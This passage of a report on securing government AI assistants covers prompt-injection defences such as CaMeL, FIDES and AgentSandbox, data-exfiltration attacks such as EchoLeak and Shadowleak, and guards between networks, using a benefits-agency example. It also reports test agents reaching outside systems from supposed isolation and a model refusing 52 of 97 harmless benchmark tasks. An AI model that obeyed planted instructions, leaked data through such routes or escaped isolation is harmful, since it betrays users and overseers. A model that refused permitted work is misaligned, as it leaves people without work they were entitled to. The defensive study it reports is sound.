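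*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026) applies the combining rule to an assistant that remembers conversations with different people. Each memory lists the people who were present. If the assistant merges two memories into one summary, only people on both lists may see it. Liu tested the design on 10,000 invented histories, and none of the 200,000 contexts it assembled contained a forbidden memory. A search that did not check these lists included forbidden memories in 82% of its contexts.

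The zero result follows almost directly from the design, provided that the system identifies people correctly and attaches the right lists. The more informative finding is that the check did not stop the assistant from retrieving facts that people were entitled to. Its first five results contained 30 percentage points more of those facts than the unchecked search's did, because forbidden memories no longer took up places.

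### When restricted data goes into training

Retrieval filters work because each passage is stored separately with its own label. Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on an organisation's own documents, removes that separation and leaves no labels inside the model for a filter to check. *A Simple Architecture for Enterprise Large Language Model Applications* (2024) gives the example of a model built for NATO documents. If a user cleared only for Confidential can get the model to reproduce a Secret document, the organisation has a serious breach.

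Under Denning's rule, a model gets the least restrictive security label that covers everything in its training data. An agency that fine-tunes a model on Secret reports has to keep the model on a Secret network, let only people with the right clearance and categories query it, and protect its files and backups as it protects the reports. Similarly, caseworkers who may not see fraud notes may not use a model trained on them, whatever instructions are in its prompt. It is usually simpler to keep restricted documents out of training and supply them through retrieval.

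Researchers are trying to make one model serve users with different permissions. One method trains a small add-on, called an adapter, for each permission group and loads only the adapters the user may use. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that such methods scale poorly when permissions change. It also argues that isolating parts of the main model is impractical because restricted knowledge is entangled there with general ability.

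That paper and *Permit* (2026) instead adjust the model's internal activity while it writes, according to what the user may see. This may well work better than an instruction in the prompt, but the restricted knowledge stays in the model, so an attacker might still be able to extract it. Until such a method can withstand determined attacks, an agency should assume that anyone who can query a model can obtain what it learned.

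### When harmless facts add up

Suppose a woman who has fled a violent partner claims benefits. Her housing file names a town, a school form gives a new pupil's start date, and a travel claim covers a clinic visit every Tuesday. Each document is routine, and a caseworker might see any of them. But with all three, her former partner could work out where to wait for her and when. This is aggregation, in which items that are harmless separately become sensitive together.

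The least upper bound of two Official labels is Official, however much the documents reveal together, and ADEPT's labels would have the same problem. Categories help a little, since a reader must hold both the housing and medical categories to see a mix of the two. But many caseworkers need both, and they can still assemble the address.

People have always been able to combine records this way, but finding and reading the files took time. An assistant can search thousands of records for one name in a few seconds, and it may combine them even if no one intends it to. A caseworker who asks for "everything relevant" to a claim could receive a paragraph describing the woman's weekly routine.

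An agency can base permission on what someone has already read. Sandhu describes the Chinese Wall, a policy for consultants who advise competing companies. A new consultant may open any bank's file, but cannot open another bank's file after reading the first. A benefits agency could block the clinic record once the housing file and school form are in the model's context. This works only for combinations that someone thought to list, and the system has to keep a record of what each person read in earlier sessions. Two colleagues could still pool what they learned. The agency could instead cap how many records one task may combine, which is cruder but needs no list.

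Booth and colleagues asked the public about combined data, among other open questions, and NIST has not settled the issue. For now, the most reliable protection is to give the assistant few records for each task, because it can combine only the records it receives.

### A filter between the assistant and its tasks

An assistant that remembers its user for months accumulates information that should not be available during a single task. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called AgentSandbox, which splits the assistant in two. A persistent agent keeps the user's profile and never deals with the outside world. For each task, it starts a short-lived agent that does the work and then disappears.

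A data minimizer sits between the persistent agent and the short-lived agent and passes on only what the task needs. A firewall with fixed rules checks everything the short-lived agent exchanges with outside services, and another filter checks its results before they return to the persistent agent. In one example, a user asks for a trip to Paris, and a compromised hotel-booking service tries to obtain her social security number. The short-lived agent cannot reveal the number because it never received it.

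Zhang and colleagues tested the design on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in banking, travel, workplace chat and office work, using a 2024 version of GPT-4o. They planted messages that told the agent to do something harmful before its real task. Averaged over the four areas:

| | No defence | Tool filter | AgentSandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 44.35% | 8.90% | 4.34% |
| Tasks completed, no attack | 83.81% | 71.24% | 82.00% |
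| Tasks completed under attack | 58.84% | 60.10% | 65.04% |

The tool filter uses a model to select the tools a task needs at the start, then removes the others. Attacks succeeded half as often against AgentSandbox as against the tool filter, and AgentSandbox lost much less useful work. These are good results for a design that adds so many checks, but the main test used one style of attack, and the attackers did not adapt to the defence. The test also measured whether attacks succeeded, which is only indirect evidence that the minimizer withheld the right data.

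The minimizer is a language model working from a prompt, so it can pass on too much information. It is in a safer position than the short-lived agent because it does not deal directly with outside services. For routine claims, a fixed rule that selects the file by its case number would be safer still.

### Agencies whose data has no labels

All these methods depend on labels, which many agencies lack. Participants at the federal roundtable described large volumes of data spread across separate systems, with inconsistent structures and varying levels of trust. ATARC reports that without consistent labels, agencies struggle to control access or ensure that AI systems handle sensitive information properly.

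Even a small share of wrong labels can cause leaks. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which defences for one type of retrieval system remained vulnerable when 5% to 10% of the labels were wrong. Inferring sensitivity from the wording of a request instead is also unreliable. In another study they cite, a filter for confidential company projects caught only 74.35% of the cases it should have when users did not name the project.

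The CISO Council's *Federal Zero Trust Data Security Guide* (2024), which officials from more than 30 US federal bodies helped write, recommends that agencies find, list, categorize and label all their data before designing the controls that rely on those labels. It gives the lead to the chief data officer rather than the security team, which makes sense because the people who run a records system know best what is in it. The guide is not binding, and it describes the effort as a strategy that takes years.

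If an agency wants an assistant before all its files are labelled, the safe choice is to keep unlabelled files out of the store until someone labels them, much as Liu's system does not save a memory when it cannot tell who was present. This would exclude much of an old archive, so the agency could start with its case system, which already records who may open each file. To label the remaining files faster, the agency can have a language model suggest labels. It can let the model restrict a file automatically, since a mistake only causes inconvenience, but a person should approve any label that gives more people access.

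## How can planted instructions be kept from steering an agent?

Permission checks can keep fraud notes and strangers' files away from the benefits assistant, but the assistant still has to read what claimants upload. Any of those documents may contain a prompt injection, which is text that the model follows as if it were an instruction. The agency can try to detect such text before the model acts on it. It can also design the system to block forbidden actions even if the model follows the text.

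Zero trust favours designing the system to limit what planted instructions can do, rather than relying on a filter to catch them. A system that relies on a filter treats whatever gets past it as safe. Zero trust assumes that an attacker is already inside, which for an AI agent means that planted text is already in the model's context. Microsoft offers designers a similar rule of thumb, that an attacker can use prompt injection to make an agent do anything it can do at a user's request.

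### Filters and trained defences

Some developers train models to ignore instructions found in documents. Others add a filter, often a second model, that flags or removes suspicious text. Most of these defences have failed against attackers who studied them and adapted, though many do well on fixed tests, which replay a published set of attacks. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which adaptive attacks got past 12 recent defences.

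Training has made the best models much harder to fool, but none withstood every attack in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. Filters and training are worth having because they reduce how many attacks reach the next control, but an agency cannot use either to show that a particular action will never happen.

### Marking data as untrusted

An integrity label records whether an outsider could have influenced a piece of data. (The confidentiality labels in the previous section record who may read it.) The simplest version has two values, trusted (T) and untrusted (U). Writing ⊕ for "combined with", as before:

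T ⊕ T = T  
T ⊕ U = U

Anything a model writes after reading untrusted text is also untrusted, including a summary that draws on both a case file and a claimant's letter. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep working across many requests, gives the example of an untrusted email, whose summary is also untrusted. Without this rule, an attacker could make planted text trusted just by having a model rephrase it.

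Labels can also list everyone who might have written a document. Combining two documents shortens the list of permitted readers, but the list of possible writers grows to include everyone listed for either document.

Before each tool call, ordinary software checks the labels against fixed rules. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) sets out two basic ones. An action with real consequences may go ahead only if trusted data led to it, and data may go only to people who are allowed to read it. An agency can apply the first rule to each argument of a call separately. For a letter, the choice to send it and the recipient's address would have to be trusted, but the body could quote the claimant's evidence. If any argument fails its rule, the software blocks the call.

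These rules work badly on an ordinary agent, which puts everything it reads into one context. Once the doctor's letter is in that context, every later choice the model makes is untrusted, including the choice to send a reply. When Costa and colleagues tested GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues also used, enforcing the rules cut the share of banking tasks that a simple agent completed from 98.8% to 37.5%.

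Dongol studies an even simpler arrangement, called a fence. When the agent first reads untrusted content, the system permanently removes every tool that a planted instruction could make the agent misuse. Dongol considers this secure if an attacker can learn no more from the agent than from an imaginary one that has the same plan and restrictions but never obeys planted text.

Dongol's computer-checked proof shows that a fenced agent passes the test whatever its task is. The proof assumes that each planted instruction triggers only one call and that secret data does not affect when the model obeys. It covers only leaks, so it does not show that the fence stops an instruction that deletes a record without revealing anything. The fence also has to be up before the agent first reads untrusted content, because otherwise a call can get through before the fence is raised.

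Dongol points out that a system that blocked every call would also pass the test. A fenced benefits assistant could read the doctor's letter and show the caseworker a summary, but it could not then write to the claimant. The agency could let a caseworker approve the reply, as long as her approval covers the exact text and address. If it covers only one use of the "send letter" tool, a planted instruction can make the assistant use that approval to send a different letter.

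### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, published by Google DeepMind in 2025, lets an agent act after reading untrusted text. It builds on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to divide the work between two language models, so that the one choosing the actions never reads the untrusted material. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its main parts:

- **The planner** is a language model that sees the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program. It does this before the system opens any untrusted document.
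- **The quarantined model** reads untrusted text and answers questions about it. It has no tools.
- **The interpreter** is ordinary software that runs the plan and calls the tools. It tags every value with its source and permitted readers, and checks each call against a policy before making it.

Suppose the benefits assistant still has the broad access of the quick design, so it can open any case file and write to any address. A caseworker asks it to read the doctor's letter uploaded for claim 4417 and confirm to the claimant which dates the letter covers. The letter contains the hidden line from earlier, about the woman's file and the mailbox in another town. From the caseworker's request alone, the planner writes four steps:

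1. Fetch the letter uploaded for claim 4417.
2. Have the quarantined model extract the start date and end date.
3. Fetch the claimant's address from case file 4417.
4. Put the dates into the agency's standard letter and send it to that address.

The interpreter fetches the letter and passes it to the quarantined model. Even if that model follows the hidden line completely, it has no tool for opening the woman's file. The plan has no step that opens the file either, and nothing in the letter can add one. The model can only return an answer, and the interpreter accepts only two dates. The interpreter tags the dates as coming from a claimant's upload and moves on to step 3. Before sending the reply, it checks that the address came from the agency's own records.

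Fixing the plan in advance is not always enough. If the caseworker instead asks the assistant to write to the doctor to verify the letter, the plan has to take the doctor's address from the letter itself. A forger can put their own address there, and the assistant would send them details of the claim without departing from the plan. The policy check has to block this. The interpreter tracks that the address came from an upload, so it can refuse the call until the caseworker has looked the doctor up in a medical register.

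CaMeL checks each tool call only when it is about to happen, so a plan may fail after the agency has already posted a letter. CaMeLoT adds a check of the whole plan before any tool runs. It converts the plan into a map of every path the plan could take, and standard verification software checks those paths against rules about the order of actions. For example, a rule might require a caseworker's approval before the assistant sends a letter stopping a payment. If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives that path as feedback and tries again. Because the map simplifies loops, CaMeLoT sometimes rejects a safe plan.

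### FIDES: hiding text from the planner

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, chooses its actions one at a time and can take some results into account. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it under a name such as "letter 1" and shows the planner only the name. The planner can pass "letter 1" to another tool or to a quarantined model without reading the text.

The planner can also open the stored text, but its own context then becomes untrusted, and the rules block most consequential actions after that. A less drastic option is to ask the quarantined model a question with a very limited answer. For example, the planner can ask whether a doctor's letter mentions an earlier report that the caseworker needs, receive only "yes" or "no", and search the case file if the answer is "yes". An attacker can falsify that answer but cannot fit a new instruction into it,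 so the agency may decide to let the planner act on it. In CaMeL, the planner would have to include the search as a possible branch before anyone opened the letter.

In May 2026, Microsoft released FIDES as part of Agent Framework, its software for building agents (*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026). Developers can use its integrity labels without building their own tracking system, but they still have to decide which data to trust.

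### When one agent instructs another

Protecting each agent separately does not protect a group of them. Suppose the assistant summarises a claimant's letter and passes the summary to a second agent that sends correspondence. The first agent treats the summary as untrusted data, but the second receives it as part of its instructions and trusts it, so a planted line that survives in the summary can change the second agent's plan.

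Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, showed that planted instructions can steer an agent even when every agent runs CaMeL. They also proved that this is possible in any hierarchy of two or more such agents if a tool returns untrusted data and the agents can freely pass results to one another. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels. One carries instructions and must not contain anything that came from a tool. The other carries data with its labels, and the receiving planner cannot read it.

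### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. The table shows the share of tasks each system completed when not under attack, and the number of attacks that succeeded in a separate test. The averages weight the four areas equally.

| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Chat | Average | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% | 152 |
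| Simple agent with rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% | 0 |
| FIDES with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% | 0 |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner enforcing the same rules, but its completion rate was 34 percentage points lower than the undefended agent's. Some of the failures were by design, because many banking tasks involve reading a file and following its instructions, which the rules forbid.

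The absence of successful attacks is also less impressive than it looks, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. The labels therefore covered every place an attack would appear, whereas an agency has to work out for itself where attacks might come from. The rules were essential to the defence, since 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES when they were switched off.

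For CaMeL, Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give an original completion rate of 67% on AgentDojo. Peters-Gill and colleagues provide newer figures from a version of the benchmark that divides each job among several agents:

| Model | Tasks completed: no defence | CaMeL | Multi-CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded: no defence | CaMeL | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
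| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL lowers task completion much less for stronger models, probably because they are better at planning for documents they have not seen. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because the benchmark looked like an attack, which partly explains its low scores. On the other 45 tasks, its completion rate fell from 91.1% to 84.4% with CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all these tests without any policies on data, so they measured only the effect of fixing the plan in advance. An agency that also checked addresses and recipients would probably see more tasks blocked.

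No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without a defence, so on this test CaMeL lowered performance by 13 percentage points without preventing any successful attacks. But the test used a fixed set of attacks, and past results with filters show that such tests are a poor guide to what an attacker who adapts can do. The argument for accepting the lower performance is that CaMeL's protection does not depend on recognising the attack.

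*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compares CaMeL with filters. None of the original attacks worked, even on the undefended model, but newly generated ones succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defence. CaMeL reduced this to 2.5%, and the agent completed 27.5% of tasks. Two filters, DeBERTa and PromptArmor, each reduced it to 7.5%. The agent completed 40% of tasks with DeBERTa and 90% with PromptArmor.

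PromptArmor looks like the better trade-off on these numbers, but the test was probably small. Every figure is a multiple of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 cases. In that case, one attack would have succeeded against CaMeL and three against PromptArmor. The new cases also came from a general classification of attacks, so they show little about how PromptArmor would fare against an attacker who targets it specifically. PromptArmor may still be the sensible choice for an assistant that only drafts text for a caseworker to read, but the case for CaMeL is much stronger once the assistant can post letters by itself.

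Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of CaMeL's failures came from having to plan before seeing the data. This should affect a benefits agency less than most users because it does the same jobs repeatedly. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, suggest saving and reusing plans for common requests. An agency could go further and have its own developers write and test the plan for each routine job, so that the language model only reads the documents.

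### Fewer requests for approval

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that the usual comparisons are unfair to designs like FIDES. An undefended agent completes more benchmark tasks, but in real use a careful organisation would have a person approve each of its consequential actions. An agent with integrity labels needs approval only when an action breaks a rule.

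PRUDENTIA is a successor to FIDES whose planner is given the rules and is meant to choose steps that comply with them. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks with no human help, compared with 50.1% for FIDES. An agent without labels that had to ask before every consequential action completed 24.3%. That agent is a reasonable baseline for a government agency, which would be unlikely to let an undefended agent send letters unsupervised.

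PRUDENTIA can also ask a person to vouch for a whole document. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals, which helps keep people from approving requests without thinking. But a mistaken endorsement does more harm than a single mistaken approval. A caseworker who vouches for a PDF after looking at it also vouches for any white text she cannot see, so the agency should show her the extracted text. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of the endorsement screens to later work.

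### What the guarantees leave out

All these guarantees depend on correct labels and policies. If an administrator marks the folder of claimants' uploads as trusted, the interpreter will accept an attacker's address as readily as the agency's own. Tallam and Miller propose tagging every value that comes from an uploaded file, so that no irreversible action can use it without an explicit exception. They also warn that policies can become duplicated and inconsistent in an organisation with hundreds of tools, and recommend keeping them in one central system.

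CaMeL and FIDES also trust the user's request. If a caseworker pastes a paragraph from a claimant's letter into her request, the planner reads everything in it, including any planted instructions. Staff therefore need a way to point to a document without pasting from it. Both designs trust the tools and their descriptions too, so they do not protect against a supplier that puts malicious instructions in them.

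The quarantined model's answers can still be false. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the model return an empty summary. In the benefits case, the hidden line could change the dates the model extracts, and the claimant would receive a properly addressed letter with the wrong dates. A summary could also pass a planted instruction on to the caseworker, who might follow it. The agency can reduce these risks by showing her the original passage next to the model's answer.

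Untrusted data can also determine which part of a plan runs. If the plan sends one letter when the sick note covers the whole month and another when it does not, a forged note controls which letter goes out. Human caseworkers have always faced the same problem with forged paper evidence, and the agency needs the same checks for genuineness in both cases.

The software that enforces the rules may also have gaps. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that CaMeL's interpreter can miss indirect influence. For example, when untrusted data decides whether the program changes a value, the interpreter can leave that value labeled as trusted. Multi-CaMeL uses the same interpreter and has the same flaw. FIDES tracks direct flows of data, but someone who can see the order of its tool calls may infer something from its choices.

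### Agents that work through a screen

These designs rely on tools with definite meanings, which an agent that operates a computer by clicking and typing lacks. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to such agents by having the planner prepare for many possible screens in advance. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches for AgentDojo tasks.

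Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the defence, the protected version completed 31 (28%) at the first attempt and 62 (57%) when given five attempts. The higher figure applies only if something can pick out the successful attempt, and an agency could hardly let an agent try five times on live benefit records.

Planted text could not add new steps to these plans, but misleading content on the screen could still steer the agent into the wrong branch of a plan. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screen with the page's code and having a second model check what the first had seen. Attacks got past both checks, and making them stricter blocked more legitimate work.

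Simple browser tasks are easier to protect. Kolluri and colleagues tested PRUDENTIA on 84 attack cases in which the user only wanted to post a comment or upvote a post. It stopped every attack without asking for approval. The system marked the websites' own buttons as trusted and hid what other users had written. The agent did not need to read that text for these tasks, but a caseworker's task usually depends on what is on the page.

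For browser agents, Christodorescu and colleagues point to ceLLMate, a system that checks the requests the browser sends to a website. A request to approve a claim has a clear meaning, whichever button or keystroke produced it. The method requires information from the website's developers, which an agency can supply for its own internal sites. Old desktop programs have no equivalent place for the check. If the benefits assistant has to use one, the agency would do better to build a small tool that performs a single defined action, such as fetching a payment date, than to give the assistant control of the screen.

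## How are data and harmful output stopped from leaving?

The benefits assistant has to send some things out, such as letters to claimants and summaries for caseworkers. Limits on what it reads and does make a leak less likely, but the agency also needs a check at each exit, because it cannot take data back once an outsider has it. Some exits are easy to miss:

| Way out | Example | Where a control can go |
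|---|---|---|
| Answer on screen | A summary of a claim | The program that displays the answer |
| Links and images in the answer | A picture the browser fetches from a website | The display program and the browser |
| Tool calls | A letter, an email or a web search | A gateway in front of the tools |
| Generated files | A spreadsheet the caseworker forwards | The folder it is saved in and the mail system |
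| Logs | Prompts sent to the supplier to help fix faults | The logging software and the contract |
| The supplier's own access | An engineer who opens a stored conversation | The supplier's systems and the contract |

The last two are the hardest to control for an agency that rents its model. A prompt log contains every case file included in the prompts. Encryption protects stored copies, but the model generally needs readable text, so the agency has to trust the supplier to some extent. The contract can limit how long the supplier keeps logs and require the agency's approval before an engineer opens one.

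### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal internal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, by sending a single email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from published accounts.

The email contained instructions worded like ordinary business correspondence. They took effect only when an employee asked Copilot a question and its search retrieved the email along with internal files. The instructions led Copilot to include an image in its answer, with internal data in the image's web address. The employee's program then sent that data to the attacker by fetching the image, without the employee clicking anything.

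The attack got past three defences. A filter for planted instructions missed the email, and a filter that removed outside links from answers missed the kind of link the attack used. The third defence let the program load images only from listed sites. The attacker's site was not listed, but a listed Microsoft service could fetch pages from other sites, so the request went through that service.

The most important missing boundary was inside Copilot, which put a stranger's email and the company's files into one context. This let the stranger's text determine what happened to the files. Reddy and Gujral argue that the attack would have failed if Copilot had never used email from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects. They also expect stricter limits on outside addresses would have stopped the automatic request. They ran no tests, so both judgments rest on their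 reading of how the attack worked.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the researchers made it public, and reported no sign that anyone had used it against customers. Among other changes, it reportedly stripped embedded images and some links from outside content and added options to restrict Copilot's use of external messages. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

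The same paper describes Shadowleak, a related attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which could read a user's Gmail and browse the web. Hidden instructions in an email made the agent visit a web address that contained data from the inbox. The attack worked every time in the researchers' controlled tests. The agent ran on the supplier's servers, so the request might never appear in the records of the user's browser or the employer's network. An agency that rents such an agent therefore cannot rely on its own gateway to detect data leaving. It has to get the supplier to enforce the agency's limits, or use the agent without web access.

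### A closed network with a few openings

It is safest to start an assistant with no outside connections and have administrators open only the routes its work requires. For the benefits assistant, these might be the case database and the service that prints letters. An agency has to enforce these limits outside the agent, because agents that OpenAI was testing in supposed isolation reached outside systems in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI has since rearranged its network so that one compromised workload cannot open internet access by itself.

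Administrators have to choose permitted destinations carefully. The EchoLeak attack sent data out through an approved service that fetched pages from elsewhere, so a service that forwards requests should be on the list only if it has its own limits. Even a request to a harmless site can leak data. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) points out that fetching a public web page is usually acceptable unless the address itself contains confidential data. A fixed list cannot make that distinction because it allows either all requests to a site or none.

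A gateway that tracks what the agent has read can allow or block each request separately. Flowsh does this for agents that use a shell, a text interface for running programs. Shell commands are hard to judge in advance because even a short one can start other programs that read files and contact servers. Flowsh therefore runs each command in a closed environment that can reach the network only through a proxy, a program that relays traffic.

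While a command runs, Flowsh records the label of every file the command opens. The proxy compares those labels with the destination of each network request before forwarding it, because a request can't be undone once it is sent. If the rules forbid the request, the proxy blocks it, and the agent can ask the user for permission to try again. Flowsh keeps file changes separate from the real files until the command finishes, so it can check them then and still discard them.

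A gateway can also search outgoing text for bank details or classification markings, as the upload filter does, and raise an alarm when an unusual amount of data leaves. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend data loss controls tuned to how agents behave. Such searches are better at catching careless staff than attackers, since a hijacked model can spell out an account number in words. Rewording the output does not get around labels, because they depend on what the model has read.

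### The release rule

Data may go only to recipients who are allowed to read it. If *R* is the set of people who may read the data and *Q* is the set of recipients, the gateway releases the data only if:

*Q* ⊆ *R*

The symbol ⊆ means that everyone in *Q* is also in *R*. Suppose the assistant reads a claimant's payslip and the agency's internal guidance on spotting forged payslips. Only people who may read both may read the result:

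{claimant, caseworker, manager} ∩ {caseworker, manager, trainer} = {caseworker, manager}

The assistant may show its answer to the caseworker but not send it to the claimant. On a classified network, the gateway compares the recipient's clearance with the data's label.

The rule also applies to answers on screen. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) proposes labeling each place where answers appear. A chat window open to the public would then show only public data, while one for logged-in staff could also show internal data.

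The gateway has to identify the actual recipients, because an email to a mailing list reaches everyone on the list and a web request reaches whoever runs the server. No gateway can control what recipients do with the data.

### Label creep

In the payslip example, the rule blocks a letter to the claimant even if the letter repeats nothing from the internal guidance. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that nobody can yet track precisely which inputs affected a model's output, so a system has to assume that the output carries the labels of every input. Labels accumulate as the assistant reads, until it can send almost nothing to anyone, a problem called label creep.

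Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated label creep in groups of agents. They generated random tasks of up to 20 tool calls and marked some calls as sensitive. Any agent that received sensitive data kept the high label from then on. They then measured the share of calls that introduced a high label or ran under one.

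In tasks with four sensitive calls out of 20, routing messages through a central coordinator raised this share by about five percentage points compared with direct links. The coordinator picks up the labels of everything that passes through it. Using more agents reduced label creep, as did confining the sensitive tools to particular agents. However, if every agent can contact every other directly, the number of links to monitor grows from 10 with five agents to 190 with 20.

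Labels spread even in the best layouts, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that a system also needs a way to lower them. The simulation involved no language models, and the share of calls with a high label is only a rough guide to how much real work the rules would block. But the conclusion does not depend much on the exact numbers, because labels that can only rise will eventually interfere with legitimate work. Starting a fresh copy of the assistant for each job does not fully solve this, since labels still build up within a job.

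### Lowering a label safely

Declassification is the controlled lowering of a confidentiality label. Security engineers use the term even for sensitive data that was never officially classified. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes it as a controlled exception that permits a specified release. The paper also suggests replacing fixed labels with estimates of how much each output reveals about its inputs. This could reduce label creep, but it seems risky for a benefits agency because a single address may be the most dangerous fact in a file.

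The safest exceptions are narrow. For example, the agency could let its standard letter tell a claimant the start and end dates of a sick note, whatever else the assistant has read. A hijacked model could hide little in those dates, because two dates within a known year allow 365 × 365 combinations, or about 17 bits of information. The woman's name and new address came to 68 bytes, or 544 bits, so an attacker would need about 32 letters to get them out.

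A person must approve letters written in free text. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a design for running agents in which each approval covers one agent, one destination and the exact content, and can be used only once.

Kim and colleagues describe another condition for releasing data to someone its label excludes: no untrusted text may have influenced the decision. Under this condition, a caseworker could order such a release herself, but the assistant could not decide on one after reading a claimant's upload.

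The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want a human to approve an agent's sending data out of a network when a mistake would have serious consequences, and they want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. But Kim and colleagues, citing Anthropic, report that users of the company's coding agent approve about 93% of permission requests and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. Most of those requests may well have been harmless.

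Flowsh asks for approval only when its rules cannot show that an action is safe. Kim and colleagues compared it with a loosely restricted environment that had to ask about every action it could not guarantee:

| | Approval requests per completed task | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 17 office tasks | 5.8 times fewer | −7.9 percentage points |
| Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks | 22.5 times fewer | −9.7 percentage points |

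In a separate test with no approvals, none of 19 attacks succeeded against Flowsh, even when the attacker fully controlled the model's output after the injection. These are strong results, but Kim and colleagues chose the office tasks themselves, and the attack test was small. Users can also still approve the wrong request, even if they get fewer of them.

### Guards between classified networks

Governments keep their most sensitive files on separate networks, but some information has to move between them. For example, an analyst might ask an AI assistant on a Secret network to draft an unclassified warning for local police. A cross-domain guard controls such transfers between networks with different security rules. Engineers call the more sensitive network the high side and the other the low side.

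The Australian Signals Directorate (2019) explains these systems in an introductory guide. The guard blocks everything by default. Sending the warning to the low side might go as follows:

1. The draft starts with a Secret label because the assistant read Secret reports. An authorised reviewer who knows the subject checks it, using software that reveals hidden content, and lowers the label.
2. The guard confirms the sender's identity and authority, and records the request.
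3. It checks that the low side may hold data with the new label.
4. It rebuilds the file in a simple standard format and rejects anything that does not fit that format.
5. It searches the text for signs of sensitive content.
6. It sends the rebuilt file through a one-way link.

The directorate warns that reviewers can't reliably find hidden content without technical help, and that they do worse when documents are long or frequent. An assistant that drafts reports quickly is likely to make documents both longer and more frequent.

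Guards also cannot stop every leak. There are practically unlimited ways to hide data inside valid data, so a guard that handles complex files can only reduce how much leaks. A message with a few fixed fields has little room for hidden data, but a hijacked model could hide a lot in the wording of a long report.

Guards are expensive to build, and the directorate expects their running costs to be well above those of other systems of similar size. They need a secure supply chain and specialist staff with security clearances. The directorate therefore suggests that organisations first consider sharing an existing guard or changing how they work so that less data has to cross. But Australian guidance requires an assured guard for any connection to a Secret or Top Secret network. For most of the benefits agency's records, which are sensitive but not Secret, an ordinary gateway with good rules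 is more proportionate.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has moved away from treating the guard as a single box between two networks. Its *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) treats cross-domain security as a way to understand and reduce the risks in each data flow. The guidance is for organisations that expect targeted attacks and would be badly harmed by one. According to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*, the NCSC is phasing out its older patterns for importing and exporting data. The new guidance also covers connections to services hosted elsewhere, which could include an AI model.

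### One-way links and air gaps

A one-way link, or data diode, is hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. If the link points into a Secret network, an assistant there can read public reports sent through it, but nothing can leave through it. The link also prevents normal two-way communication, so the receiving side cannot confirm that a file arrived or ask for a missing part, and the assistant cannot look anything up on the web.

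A diode also does not inspect what passes through it. A public report could contain planted instructions for the assistant to hide secrets in the next report it exports by another route. The directorate describes the same risk with malicious software, which an attacker sends to the high side to leak data back along the return path. Imports therefore need checking even when the link is one-way.

An air gap goes further by physically separating a network from all others. Data gets in and out only on removable media, such as USB drives, or through a guard. An AI system behind an air gap runs on local hardware, so the supplier receives no logs and has no remote access.

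According to ATARC's account of the federal roundtable, US agencies are investing in air-gapped AI but find it harder to scale, operate and equip with tools. An agency has to own enough computing power for its busiest hours and carry in every update. If its hardware can run only a small model, that model may be much easier to hijack than the best commercial ones. The USB drive used for updates also temporarily connects the system to the outside, and the directorate notes that attackers have crossed air gaps on removable media. Inside an air-gapped system, the agency still needs permission checks, because an assistant could show a file to a user who has no need to know its contents.

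### Harmful output

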